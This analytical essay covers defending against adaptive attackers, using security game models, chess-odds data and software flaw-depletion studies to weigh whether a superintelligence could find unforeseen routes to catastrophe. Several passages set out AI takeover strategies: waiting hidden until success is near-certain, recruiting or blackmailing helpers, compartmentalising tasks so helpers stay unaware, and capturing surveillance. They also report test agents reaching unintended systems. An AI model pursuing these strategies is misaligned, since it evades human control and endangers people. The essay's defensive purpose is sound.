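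Bier addresses the problem of many targets by making attacks less worthwhile in general. Her model gives the attacker an opportunity cost K, which covers the resources an attack uses, the expected retaliation and the value of what the attacker could have done instead. The attacker strikes only if the highest aᵢ × pᵢ exceeds K. Defenders can raise K without knowing which target the attacker would choose, for example by threatening retaliation or offering aid to those who don't attack.

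Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, also analyses spending that protects every site at once, such as border defence and intelligence. Such measures have an advantage against an attacker who picks the best route, because they weaken all the routes together. In the town example, making every route a tenth less likely to succeed would cut the attacker's best chance from 30% to 27%. Closing the 30% route completely would cut it only to 28%, because the attacker could switch to the next best route.

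Powell separately considers threats that are partly natural and partly deliberate, such as disease. Besides any protection it gives against deliberate attacks, public health spending reduces the toll of natural outbreaks, which do not adapt to the spending. That benefit remains whatever terrorists do.

Contrary to common practice, the defender in Bier's model prefers to make defences public, because they can redirect an attacker only if the attacker can see them. Monrad and colleagues recommend the opposite, strategic ambiguity, for DNA suppliers. The advice differs because Bier's defender chooses how weak each target will be, whereas nobody chose which suppliers would be careless, and a list of them would help attackers. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, examines a related dilemma, in which a defender knows that a site is weak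 and the attacker does not. Strengthening the site makes an attack on it less damaging but may also reveal that it was weak.

### The trouble with fixed attack probabilities

Official risk assessments have often left out the attacker's choice. The US Department of Homeland Security adopted a method that engineers had developed for nuclear reactor accidents. Its risk formula multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that the attack succeeds and by the damage it would do. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object that the probability of an attack depends on what the attacker learns before deciding, so experts can't estimate it in advance as a fixed quantity.

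They imagine two possible attacks, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance. Without preparation, either attack would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can prepare heavily for one, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts each death toll to 200,000. The attacker cares only about succeeding, and B is twice as likely to succeed, so a defender using the standard method would predict B and prepare only for that attack.

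The prediction fails if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 40% chance that it won't, in which case the attacker tries A. Defending only against B would save 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defence would save 576,000. Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can test both attacks and picks A if both would work. Their figures imply the following expected deaths.

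| What the attacker can test first | Chance of a successful attack | Deaths if all defence goes to B | Deaths if defence is split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither attack | 60% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| B only | 72% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both attacks | 72% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Concentrating on the most likely attack is the right choice if the attacker is ignorant, but a bad mistake if the attacker is well informed. These numbers are invented, and splitting the defence would mean 60,000 more deaths if the attacker knew nothing extra. But the harm from guessing wrong grows quickly as the attacker can learn more.

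When the attacker can test both attacks, the chance of an attempt falls to 72%, because an attacker who finds that neither would work doesn't try. Brown and Cox therefore say that this is when the defender's risk is lowest. But the chance of a successful attack is also 72%, the same as when the attacker could test only B. The attacker has only stopped making attempts that would fail, which may be bad for the defenders, who learn from failures.

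Past attacks can mislead defenders too, because what attackers chose before is a poor guide to how well they would do at something else. In another invented example, strengthening the defences against type A attacks could backfire, even though 46% of them have succeeded and only 11% of type B. The rate for A is higher because the attackers sent almost all their elite members on type A attacks. Elite members succeed 50% of the time at A and 91% at B, and ordinary ones 5% at A and 10% at B. If better defences against A push everyone towards B, the success rate of both groups roughly doubles. The 91% rests on only 11 attacks, so a real analyst would doubt it, but the general point still holds.

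Brown and Cox recommend that defenders consider everything the attacker might know and choose the defence with the least bad worst case, rather than relying on one set of probabilities. They also recommend spending more to help infrastructure keep working after damage from any cause.

### Waiting to see where the attack comes

A defender can also deal with uncertainty by letting the attacker reveal the weak points. Böhme and Moore modelled a company that owns an asset worth $1 million and faces 25 possible attacks. Each successful attack costs the company $25,000. The easiest attack is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on in steps of $1,000. In every round, the company decides what to protect, and then the attacker uses the cheapest attack still open if it is profitable.

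If the company knows exactly what each attack costs, it buys 11 defences and suffers no attacks. The other 14 of the 25 routes remain open, but the cheapest of them would cost the attacker $26,000, more than the $25,000 it could take.

The best policy depends on how unsure the company is about which attacks are cheap, and on whether it can add defences later. If it is moderately unsure and has only one chance to buy defences, it should buy 12, and attacks occur in 2.4% of rounds. If it can add defences later, it should start with nine and fix other weaknesses as the attacker exposes them. Attacks then occur in 6.1% of rounds, but the return on security spending rises from 31% to 53%. If the company is much more unsure and has only one chance, it should buy nothing. If it can add defences later, it should buy seven at the start, and attacks occur in about 16% of rounds.

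So a company that leaves known holes open until an attacker uses them may be behaving sensibly. Böhme and Moore add that this reasoning covers only the company's own losses, and that the public may need more protection than the company would choose to buy.

Reacting to attacks can work even against a very well-informed attacker. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the defender's strategy completely and that the defender doesn't know all the vulnerabilities. They still found that a reactive defender can do as well as the best defender who plans ahead, but one condition is that no single attack is catastrophic. A bank can lose money to a new kind of fraud and fix the problem the following month, but a civilisation that waits for an engineered pandemic to reveal its greatest weakness may not get a chance to fix it.

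Böhme and Moore's figures also show that a defence that stops every attack can fail when the attacker becomes more capable, even if the company's systems stay the same. Suppose a more capable attacker could carry out every attack for half the price. The most expensive of the 25 would then cost $19,500 instead of $39,000, and all of them would be profitable. The company would need 25 defences to stop the attacks completely, instead of 11.

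### Would a highly capable adversary switch more often?

Human attackers switch routes less than the rule of the maximum predicts. Nobody has observed how an adversary far more capable than its defenders responds to a patch, so we can only infer its response from why people fail to switch.

Lack of skill is probably the barrier to switching routes that would weaken most for a highly capable adversary. Someone who has learned to break into houses can't easily take up forging bank cards, and a group with one trained chemist will keep trying chemical weapons. An adversary that could master a new field quickly would lose little by switching.

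People also stick to habits and reason imperfectly. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2010), in *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, had people play attackers in a laboratory game where breaking one link defeated the whole network. Under one set of rules, the best strategy was to pick a single target at random, and attackers did so more than 80% of the time. Under different rules, the best strategy in theory was to spread the attack evenly, yet attackers still struck a single target almost 45% of the time. Defenders can benefit from such errors, but it would be unwise to rely on them against an adversary that plans much better than people do.

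A more capable attacker should spend less on research and planning, but it would still need materials, machinery and time. RAND's greenhouse-gas scenario, for example, would need a large chemical industry whoever designed it. Patches that force an attacker to do slow, visible physical work should therefore remain more effective than those that only require it to find out a secret.

Whether an attacker's aims are fixed depends on what it wants and has little to do with its ability. Bier notes that if terrorists care only about a few famous buildings, protecting those buildings may remove the threat. An AI that wanted power in general would probably accept many routes to it, but one that needed access to a specific data centre, for example, would have fewer substitutes.

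An attacker's patience may matter as much as any of these. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success reaches some threshold. If each day brings a 1-in-1,000 chance that a route becomes nearly certain to work, an attacker who can wait 1,000 days has a 63% chance of seeing such a day. Human conspirators find waiting hard because they quarrel, lose interest or talk to the police. A hidden AI might have none of these problems.

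However, a highly capable AI might have more to lose, because a failed attack could deprive it of the computers it runs on, and it might be able to get much of what it wanted by lawful means. In Bier's terms, its K would be high, which makes any given attack less attractive. But the same fear of failure would lead it to wait until it was nearly sure of success, so defenders who saw no attempts could not conclude that their patches were working.

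## Can defenders foresee the routes of a more capable attacker?

Some hijackers turned to kidnapping, and some card fraudsters moved to foreign cash machines. Defenders already knew about both routes, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry about routes that nobody has listed.

### The argument for an unforeseen route

They make the argument in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has three premises:

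1. A superintelligence will have some channel through which it can affect the world.
2. Any channel it can use for good, it can also use for ill.
3. It will be better at finding channels than people are at closing them.

They conclude that closing the foreseeable channels would still leave it a way to do enormous harm.

They begin with two familiar patches, DNA screening and computer security. They doubt that screening could cover every laboratory in the world or resist a clever AI. Foreign spies can listen to American officials' calls through a security flaw in the telephone network that regulators are struggling to fix. They think less capable AI could fix many superficial flaws, but an AI able to secure the whole internet against a superintelligence would almost surely be dangerous itself.

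They then suppose that both patches succeed completely. A superintelligence could still start a religion, or buy robots and have them build a secret laboratory, but they think it would most likely use a route nobody had anticipated.

A superintelligence would almost certainly have some channel for affecting the world, because an AI that can't affect anything is of no use to its owner. Developers may also be wrong about which channels an AI has. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents being tested had reached real systems that their developers had not meant them to reach.

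Any channel that lets an AI be useful also lets it do harm, but not necessarily catastrophic harm. An AI that could only answer yes or no when engineers asked whether a bridge was safe might kill people by approving a bad design, but it is much harder to see how it would take over the world. However, companies want AI that writes software, deals with customers and runs equipment, which requires channels that let it do far more.

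A superintelligence would, almost by definition, search for routes better than people do. But even a perfect searcher can't find a route that doesn't exist, so the argument also assumes that at least one good enough route remains after defenders have closed the ones they know. Yudkowsky and Soares can't give an example of a route nobody can anticipate, since naming it would make it foreseeable. The lack of an example therefore isn't evidence against them, but it does mean the assumption needs other support.

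### Predicting the result without the moves

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another page on the book's website, supports this with an example from chess. Yudkowsky and Soares can't predict the moves of Stockfish 17, a chess program that plays far better than any human, because they would have to play as well as it does. But they can easily predict that it would beat them. They expect that as AI gets smarter, its actions in the real world will likewise become harder to predict, but it will become easier to predict that it will get what it wants.

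A beginner may not see how Stockfish will win, but that doesn't make the beginner's position safe. Similarly, being unable to describe exactly how a catastrophe would unfold is not a good reason to dismiss the danger. RAND's failure to find a conclusive extinction scenario is therefore only limited reassurance.

The comparison with chess also suggests that a complete list of hazards would not be enough. Chess players know every rule and can see every piece, but they still lose because they can't work out all the consequences. Defenders might similarly know about every step in an attack without realising that the steps could be combined.

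But we are confident that Stockfish will win partly because we have seen strong programs beat weaker players many times, under fixed rules and with both sides starting with the same pieces. Nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with humanity, and humanity would start with nearly all the factories, weapons and money.

### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players traditionally make an uneven match fair by having the stronger player start without some pieces, which is called giving odds. Games played this way are a rough test of how much material it takes to offset a difference in skill.

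Players measure skill with Elo ratings. If one player is rated D points below the other, the weaker player's expected share of the points is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing the chess engine Stockfish 14 when it started without some of its pieces. titotal is an amateur rated about 1100 and Stockfish 14 is rated about 3549, so their ratings imply that titotal has about one chance in 1.3 million of winning an equal game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. Without a rook, it won nearly all of them, and titotal needed about 50 games to win once.

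titotal's method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, a side without its queen has 30 points of material against 39, so the opponent has 30% more. Once the players have exchanged all their knights and bishops, the count is 18 against 27, and the opponent has 50% more. Stockfish also had fewer pieces left to set traps with. titotal concludes that there is always some imbalance of resources too large for intelligence to overcome.

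That must be true at the extreme, since no program can win with a bare king. But Stockfish was the wrong program for measuring the limit, because it looks for moves that work against nearly perfect replies, which is a poor way to play a lost position against an amateur. Enthusiasts have since adapted another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces. According to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, they trained it against programs that imitate human players, so it learned to exploit the mistakes people tend to make.

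The adapted program does much better. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports the program's results when it played without a rook, in slow games against strong club players and masters and in fast games against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, gives the results of three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players of fast chess. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public contest in which the program gave up its queen and its opponent gave up only a knight.

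| Leela's handicap | Time for the human player | Opponent | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players, average rating 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Knight | A few minutes | Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
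| Queen | About a minute | Nakamura | Drew the match |
| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong | Lost 14–20 |

Xiong, a grandmaster rated above 2700 in fast chess, was the only player to beat the program overall in the queen-for-knight contest, although masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at that speed.

These results would have surprised many people a few years ago. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimated that AlphaZero, an earlier program, would play at a rating of only about 1500 without its queen, so a grandmaster should reliably crush it. But the Leela Chess Zero project now estimates that its program, playing fast games without its queen, would break even against an opponent close to the strength of an International Master, the rank below grandmaster. A grandmaster would still be the favourite,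 but by much less than the earlier estimate implied.

Thinking time makes a large difference. Playing without a rook, the program performed like a player rated 2909 in the fast games but only 2321 in the slow ones. A player rated that far below an opponent would normally score about 3% of the points. Even in the slow games, everyone who beat the program played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some people who reached 90–92% lost.

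The number of options open to an attacker also matters. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess reports beating the program within about ten attempts when it started without its knights and bishops. The commenter's explanation is that a superhuman search is much more powerful when there is a lot to search. If that holds outside chess, it is another reason to prefer measures that weaken every route at once.

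Chess is still a poor model of a real conflict. titotal points out that the real world has secrets, new technology, betrayal and far more possible strategies, all of which favour the more intelligent side. But humans could also have an advantage in resources much greater than a queen. If people discovered a rogue AI early, it might face all the world's armies while still depending on humans for its electricity and computers. Readers of titotal's post objected that a superintelligence would stay hidden until it was sure to win. The objection is serious because defenders might not know that a conflict had begun, as both players in a chess game do.

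So the chess comparison supports a more limited prediction than Yudkowsky and Soares make, which is that the more capable side will usually win unless it starts with far too few resources or its opponent has plenty of time. Nobody knows what the equivalent of a queen would be in a contest with a superintelligence.

### Sotos on tools and time

Sotos's reply is mostly about what the more capable side starts with. He separates a "central system", which does the thinking, from the "peripheral systems" it acts through, such as weapons, laboratories and computer networks. He counts words as a peripheral system, so he doesn't claim that an AI limited to conversation would be harmless. But an AI with no peripheral systems would resemble a patient with locked-in syndrome, who can think but can't move or speak.

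People already control the tools that a superintelligence would start with, and they have increasingly good software to help them use those tools. Sotos therefore expects nearly every threat from a superintelligence to appear first as a threat from people. Bostrom describes a superintelligence that designs a plague and tricks people into making it. Sotos thinks malevolent people with specialised software could do the same sooner, and that limiting what a laboratory can be made to do would help against both threats.

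Sotos also argues that defending against a superintelligence is not hopeless. A superintelligence is not all-seeing by definition, and it might become superintelligent well before it becomes invulnerable. Even if a machine became superintelligent within minutes and immediately worked out a perfect plan for resisting human attack, the plan might require seven billion doses of vaccine-resistant smallpox, the DNA sequence of every person alive, or a 5G transmitter every 1,000 feet across the world. However clever the machine was, it would have to wait for these things, and people who had prepared could use this delay, which Sotos calls a "vulnerability window", to frustrate the plan.

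He adds that snakes, whose brains are tiny, kill about 100,000 people a year. This shows that intelligence doesn't protect against everything, but it is weak evidence about who would win a long contest, because snakes have killed people throughout history without getting any closer to gaining control over humans.

The argument about delay is much better, though it has two limits. Sotos chose plans that are very slow, and a superintelligence would be free to choose a faster one. A plan that used only goods already in warehouses would leave a short window. A delay also helps only if somebody notices what is happening in time:

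time to notice + time to respond < time to prepare

Suppose an attack takes 24 months to prepare, and defenders need 18 months to notice it and nine to respond. They would be three months too late. If requiring suppliers to report unusual purchases cut the time to notice to 12 months, the defenders would finish three months early. They wouldn't need to know what the purchases were for, so a measure like this could work against a route nobody had listed.

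Yudkowsky and Soares think greater intelligence would shorten the preparation. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they argue that Einstein's theory of relativity did not need eight years of testing, because a civilisation that already had spaceflight could have tested it in less than a day with clocks on satellites. Sometimes a test is unnecessary. The engineers who built the GPS satellites, for example, programmed them with two clocks, one using Einstein's theory and one not, so the satellites could work whichever was right.

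This argument is persuasive about research but less so about manufacturing. The one-day test requires a satellite and a rocket to launch it, and developing the industry to build them took decades. However, a superintelligence built today would start with the satellites already in orbit and everything else people have made. Manufacturing would slow its plans only where they required something new or huge quantities of something.

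### New inventions and human helpers

Sotos's own chart of existential threats contains an exception to his claim that people will pose each threat first. It lists 11 threats, including nuclear weapons, engineered plagues and killer robots, and shows what kind of intelligence must exist before each can appear. Only one, which he labels "New Inventions", requires a superintelligence.

He says little about this category. He writes that a superintelligence might invent new tools, but wouldn't need to if people had left the existing ones unguarded. That is a good reason to guard the existing tools, but if people do, the obvious alternative is to invent new ones. So the better his programme works, the more safety depends on stopping new tools, a threat he barely discusses. His best defence is that new tools still have to be built with existing ones, so the delays he describes would apply to them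 too.

Human helpers could reduce those delays, because they already have hands, vehicles, bank accounts and sometimes laboratories. According to *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an AI with internet access could pay people, blackmail them, trick them or ask for their help. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their organisations from prison. They think a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough.

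Their evidence that AI can get people to act is real but modest. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter its users, many of them demanded it back, even though the model had not been trying to recruit supporters. Another language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. These actions fall far short of doing dangerous work in secret for months.

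Helpers can also give a plan away. If each helper independently has a 5% chance of going to the police, a plan with two helpers stays secret about 90% of the time, but a plan with 20 stays secret only about 36% of the time. Plans that need many helpers are therefore more likely to be exposed, unless the AI divides the work so that no helper understands its purpose. For example, a courier who thinks a package contains ordinary laboratory supplies would have no reason to report it.

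Robots would remove this risk. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to voluntarily put AI in charge of many of them, and note that the longer AI takes to become very capable, the more robots there will be. A superintelligence would begin with existing tools, as Sotos says, but those tools improve every year.

### The urn of inventions

People also invent new hazards without a superintelligence. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

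Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make, requiring only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. In the imagined world, a government could try to ban nuclear physics, but others would rediscover the secret. It could confiscate batteries and glass, but people would hide some. Before physicists did the research, nobody knew whether nuclear weapons would be easy or hard to make.

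Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a crime, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. He considers the hypothesis unproven but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

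He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could do this.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to cause it | A nuclear first strike that the enemy could not answer |
| 2b | Many people each do slight damage that adds up to disaster | Global warming several times worse than the real kind |
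| 0 | A technology has a hidden flaw and causes disaster by accident | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, shows how experts can overlook a danger of the last type. The designers expected about six megatons, and eight at most. The explosion reached 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The designers were among the best-informed people in the world on the subject, and no adversary was trying to mislead them.

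Bostrom considers the usual patches and finds that none works in general. Restricting materials fails if they are already everywhere, and threatening punishment fails against people who don't mind being caught. One laboratory's caution doesn't ensure that others will be careful. Halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might cut the first type of risk by only 5% or 10%, since some technologies would need just one such person. Stopping all technological progress would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

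Bostrom therefore turns to policing and global governance, which don't depend on knowing the technology in advance. Extremely effective policing could stop individuals from using any black ball, and global governance could restrain states, which police can't control. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP.

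Bostrom says almost nothing about the disadvantages because he considers them well known. They are serious, since a government with such a system could keep itself in power indefinitely. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears, and warns against relying too much on governance.

Bostrom's remedies are also designed for human inventors and human criminals. A superintelligence could deliberately search for technologies that would by default destroy civilization, rather than come across them by chance, and keep what it found secret. Watching every person on Earth would hinder it only where it needed people, and an AI that gained control of the surveillance system would have an excellent tool for taking power. Even if the AI stayed on humanity's side, rapid progress could create new hazards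 faster than people could identify them. The dangers of such progress listed in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* include technologies that nobody has yet concretely anticipated.

### How many routes are left?

The argument for an unforeseen route therefore depends mainly on how many routes exist that defenders can't list and physical limits don't block. Suppose there are n unlisted routes, each with an independent probability q that someone could carry it out before defenders stopped it. The chance that at least one would work is

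1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 1%, the chance that at least one unlisted route is workable is about 10% with ten routes and 63% with a hundred, and it is almost certain with a thousand. Only the routes an attacker can find count. If a thousand such routes exist, a human attacker who could discover only ten would have about a 10% chance of finding a workable one, while a superintelligence that discovered them all would almost certainly have one.

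Physical limits lower q, the chance that any one route works. If material requirements and delays reduced q from 1% to 0.1%, the chance that at least one of a hundred routes works would be only about 10%, though with a thousand routes it would still be 63%. These figures assume that the routes are independent, but many would share a requirement such as electricity, computers or human workers. If defenders lost control of a shared requirement, many routes could open at once.

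Nobody knows n or q, and the history of invention supports both sides. In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, one of the world's leading nuclear physicists, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about this in the newspaper and almost immediately thought of a route Rutherford had missed, the nuclear chain reaction. But building the bomb took until 1945 and required one of the largest industrial projects in history.

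Yudkowsky and Soares have good reason to say that defenders should not feel safe just because they have finished their list. But their claim that hardening the world almost surely wouldn't work requires n to be large and q not to be tiny, and the chess results can't establish either. Sotos's confidence that limiting tools could work requires nearly the opposite. Closing one listed hazard may leave both numbers unchanged, but a patch that makes large purchases visible or physical work slower can reduce q even for routes nobody has thought of.

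## Does fixing software flaws one by one ever use them up?

Once defenders have closed every route they know of, an attacker's chance of getting in depends on how many unknown routes remain. Nobody can count these in biology or politics, but researchers can try to in software, because every security flaw is somewhere in the code. Developers keep dated copies of each version of the code, so researchers can often work out when a programmer introduced a flaw and when someone removed it. Companies and volunteers have also been hunting for flaws for decades and have published thousands of them. This makes software the best-measured case of defenders removing dangers one at a time.

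Software is also unusually easy to patch. A company can copy one fix to millions of computers at almost no cost, whereas every DNA supplier has to run and keep paying for its own screening. If fixing flaws one by one doesn't use them up even in software, there is little reason to expect better results where each patch is expensive.

*Depletion* is the decline in a program's remaining vulnerabilities as people find and fix them. If a program starts with 100 flaws and its developers remove 60 without adding any, an attacker should need longer to find one. Researchers see only the flaws that people report, so they have looked for depletion by checking whether reports about a program become rarer as it ages.

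### Do reports of flaws dry up?

Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, used a standard model from reliability engineering in which every flaw has the same chance of discovery each month. The expected number of reports then falls exponentially:

reports per month = N × b × e^(−bt)

N is the number of flaws at release, b is the monthly rate at which people find each remaining flaw, and t is the software's age in months. With 100 flaws and a rate of 2%, people would report about two flaws a month at first and about one a month after three years.

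Rescorla tried to fit this curve to reports on four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, and found no significant decline in any of them. He then grouped flaws by the year they entered the software and found a clear decline only for 1999. When he pooled all the data, which he knew would exaggerate any decline, he got a half-life of about 2.5 years at best. Severe flaws seemed to disappear slightly more slowly than ordinary ones. He concluded that he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which would make the supply of flaws effectively endless.

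Failing to detect a decline is weak evidence that there wasn't one, especially with so few flaws. One of the four systems had only 39. Rescorla also warned that the dates in his source, a public index of vulnerabilities, were of poor quality.

But he drew a practical conclusion that still matters. Publishing a flaw, even together with a fix, tells attackers how to break into every computer whose owner hasn't installed the fix. Publication therefore reduces the damage only if

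p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

where p is the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw, C_public is the damage attackers do once everyone knows about it, and C_private is the extra damage they do while only they know. If secret use adds a fifth to the damage, p has to exceed 83%. If the stock of flaws is enormous, p is close to zero for any one of them, and publication does more harm than good.

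Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, measured how often people independently find the same flaw. Between 2002 and 2004, Microsoft's security bulletins credited outside finders for 182 flaws. For 14 of them (7.7%), at least two people had independently reported the flaw before Microsoft released a fix. If the supply of flaws were practically endless and people found them at random, two people would almost never find the same one.

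Ozment suggests that people rediscover flaws because they use similar tools, search the same important parts of a program, and rush to look for each new kind of flaw. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 flaws in software for handling images. The 7.7% shows that different people's searches overlap. It is far below 83%, but it covers only the months in which Microsoft was preparing each fix, so it isn't enough to decide whether publishing flaws is worthwhile.

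Ozment also looked for depletion in better data. He chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, and traced each flaw through the history of the code to find when it had appeared. People had found 39 flaws in version 2.2 over 30 months. Two of the ten models he tried fitted these data, and both implied depletion. About four flaws remained according to one model and about 11 according to the other. Ozment did not consider this conclusive, because a model without depletion might also have fitted the data.

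Both estimates were probably much too low. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) tracked the next version of OpenBSD, released less than six months later with mostly the same code. Over seven and a half years, people reported 87 flaws that had been there from the start, while the earlier models implied a total of 43 to 50. The later study drew on more databases, which may explain part of the gap. Ozment has since told readers to use its results on depletion instead of his earlier ones.

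The longer record is better evidence that flaws do get used up. Reports of the original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. But the decline was slow, and people took at least 2.6 years to find half of the original flaws they eventually reported. Only one of seven models fitted the data well. It implies that people had found about 68% of the original flaws, which would leave roughly 40 after more than seven years of work by a security-conscious team. Later versions also introduced new flaws, which made up 53 of the 140 reported during the study.

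Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the comparison to 2020 and added 1,630 flaws in the Firefox web browser. For each date, they counted the flaws already in the software that people discovered only later. This number generally fell over time relative to the amount of code in both programs, though newly written code was not reliably safer than old code. They cautioned that their figures for recent years might be too low, since people would keep finding flaws that were already there.

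Reports can also fall because fewer people are looking for flaws. None of these studies could measure search effort, which probably matters a lot. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, looked at 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, and found that the number of people contributing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes.

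### Six flaws or six thousand

In 2014 the security writer Bruce Schneier asked whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Guido (2014), in *software security, disclosure, and bug bounties*, replies to a post that illustrated the question with numbers. If a program has six flaws, fixing one removes a sixth of them, but if it has 6,000, fixing one makes no noticeable difference.

Guido thinks the answer depends on how developers build the program. He says OpenSSH, which lets people log in securely to remote computers, has few flaws because its code changes little and follows a well-understood specification. A browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages, has many. Browser makers compete on its speed and sometimes rewrite it several times a year, so they probably add about as many flaws as they fix.

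He proposes using the price of a flaw to tell the two apart. Many companies pay outsiders who report flaws. If a company can buy flaws for $500 each and fixes more than ten a month, flaws in its software are probably dense, and buying one more achieves little. Guido thought in 2014 that Mozilla could buy Firefox flaws almost at will for less than $1,000 each. If the price rises over the years while outsiders report fewer flaws, the developers are probably making progress.

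This is a sensible measure of how hard flaws are to find with current methods, but it can't reveal flaws that those methods miss. Rescorla mentions several flaws in OpenSSH that dated from the original code and that its developers had missed in their own audits.

Schneier's question also leaves out how many flaws an attacker needs. Fixing one of six flaws leaves five, and an attacker who can find any one of them may still get in. Rescorla cites an argument by the security engineer Ross Anderson that a large number of obscure flaws favours the attacker, who has to find only one while the defender has to find them all.

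### What is left for the attacker

A simple model shows how close to perfect the defender has to be. Suppose a program has V flaws. The defender finds and fixes each with probability d, the attacker finds each with probability a, and the two search independently. The attacker can use a flaw only if it finds the flaw and the defender misses it, so the expected number is

usable flaws = V × a × (1 − d)

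and the chance that the attacker has none at all is

chance of none = (1 − a × (1 − d))^V

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, an attacker finds half of them and a defender fixes 99%. On average, ten flaws remain unfixed and the attacker finds five of those. The chance that the attacker finds no unfixed flaws is only 0.7%. The defender would have to fix 99.86% of the flaws to raise that chance to 50%, and 99.99% to raise it to 95%.

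These figures look hopeless for the defender largely because they assume independence. Ozment's data on rediscovery suggest that real searches overlap. Suppose the defender fixes only 600 of the 1,000 flaws, but these include all 500 that the attacker can find. The attacker can use none of the 400 that remain, so this defender is much safer than the one who fixed 99%.

So the defender only needs to find every flaw that the attacker could find, and to find it first. That is realistic against an attacker with the same tools and less time, but much harder against one that searches better than the defender does. Suppose the attacker can find 500 flaws, and the defender's methods never reveal 50 of them. Those 50 would remain even if the defender repeated the same search a hundred times.

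A highly capable adversary might also increase V. A quirk in a program becomes a vulnerability only when somebody works out how to exploit it, so an attacker who invents a new technique can create new vulnerabilities in code that looked harmless. Ozment treats sudden clusters of discoveries as a possible sign that people have learned a new way to find vulnerabilities.

### Firefox in 2026

When tools for finding flaws suddenly improved, researchers got an unusually direct test of how much earlier searches had missed. In early 2026, Anthropic searched Firefox with its AI model Claude Opus 4.6 and reported 22 security flaws, 14 of them high-severity, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Security researchers had studied this code for decades and tested it continuously by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether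 it crashes.

Then, in April, Mozilla used an early version of a more capable Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, and fixed 271 more flaws in a single release, Firefox 150. It fixed 423 security flaws in total that month, almost 20 times its 2025 monthly average of 21.5, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026).

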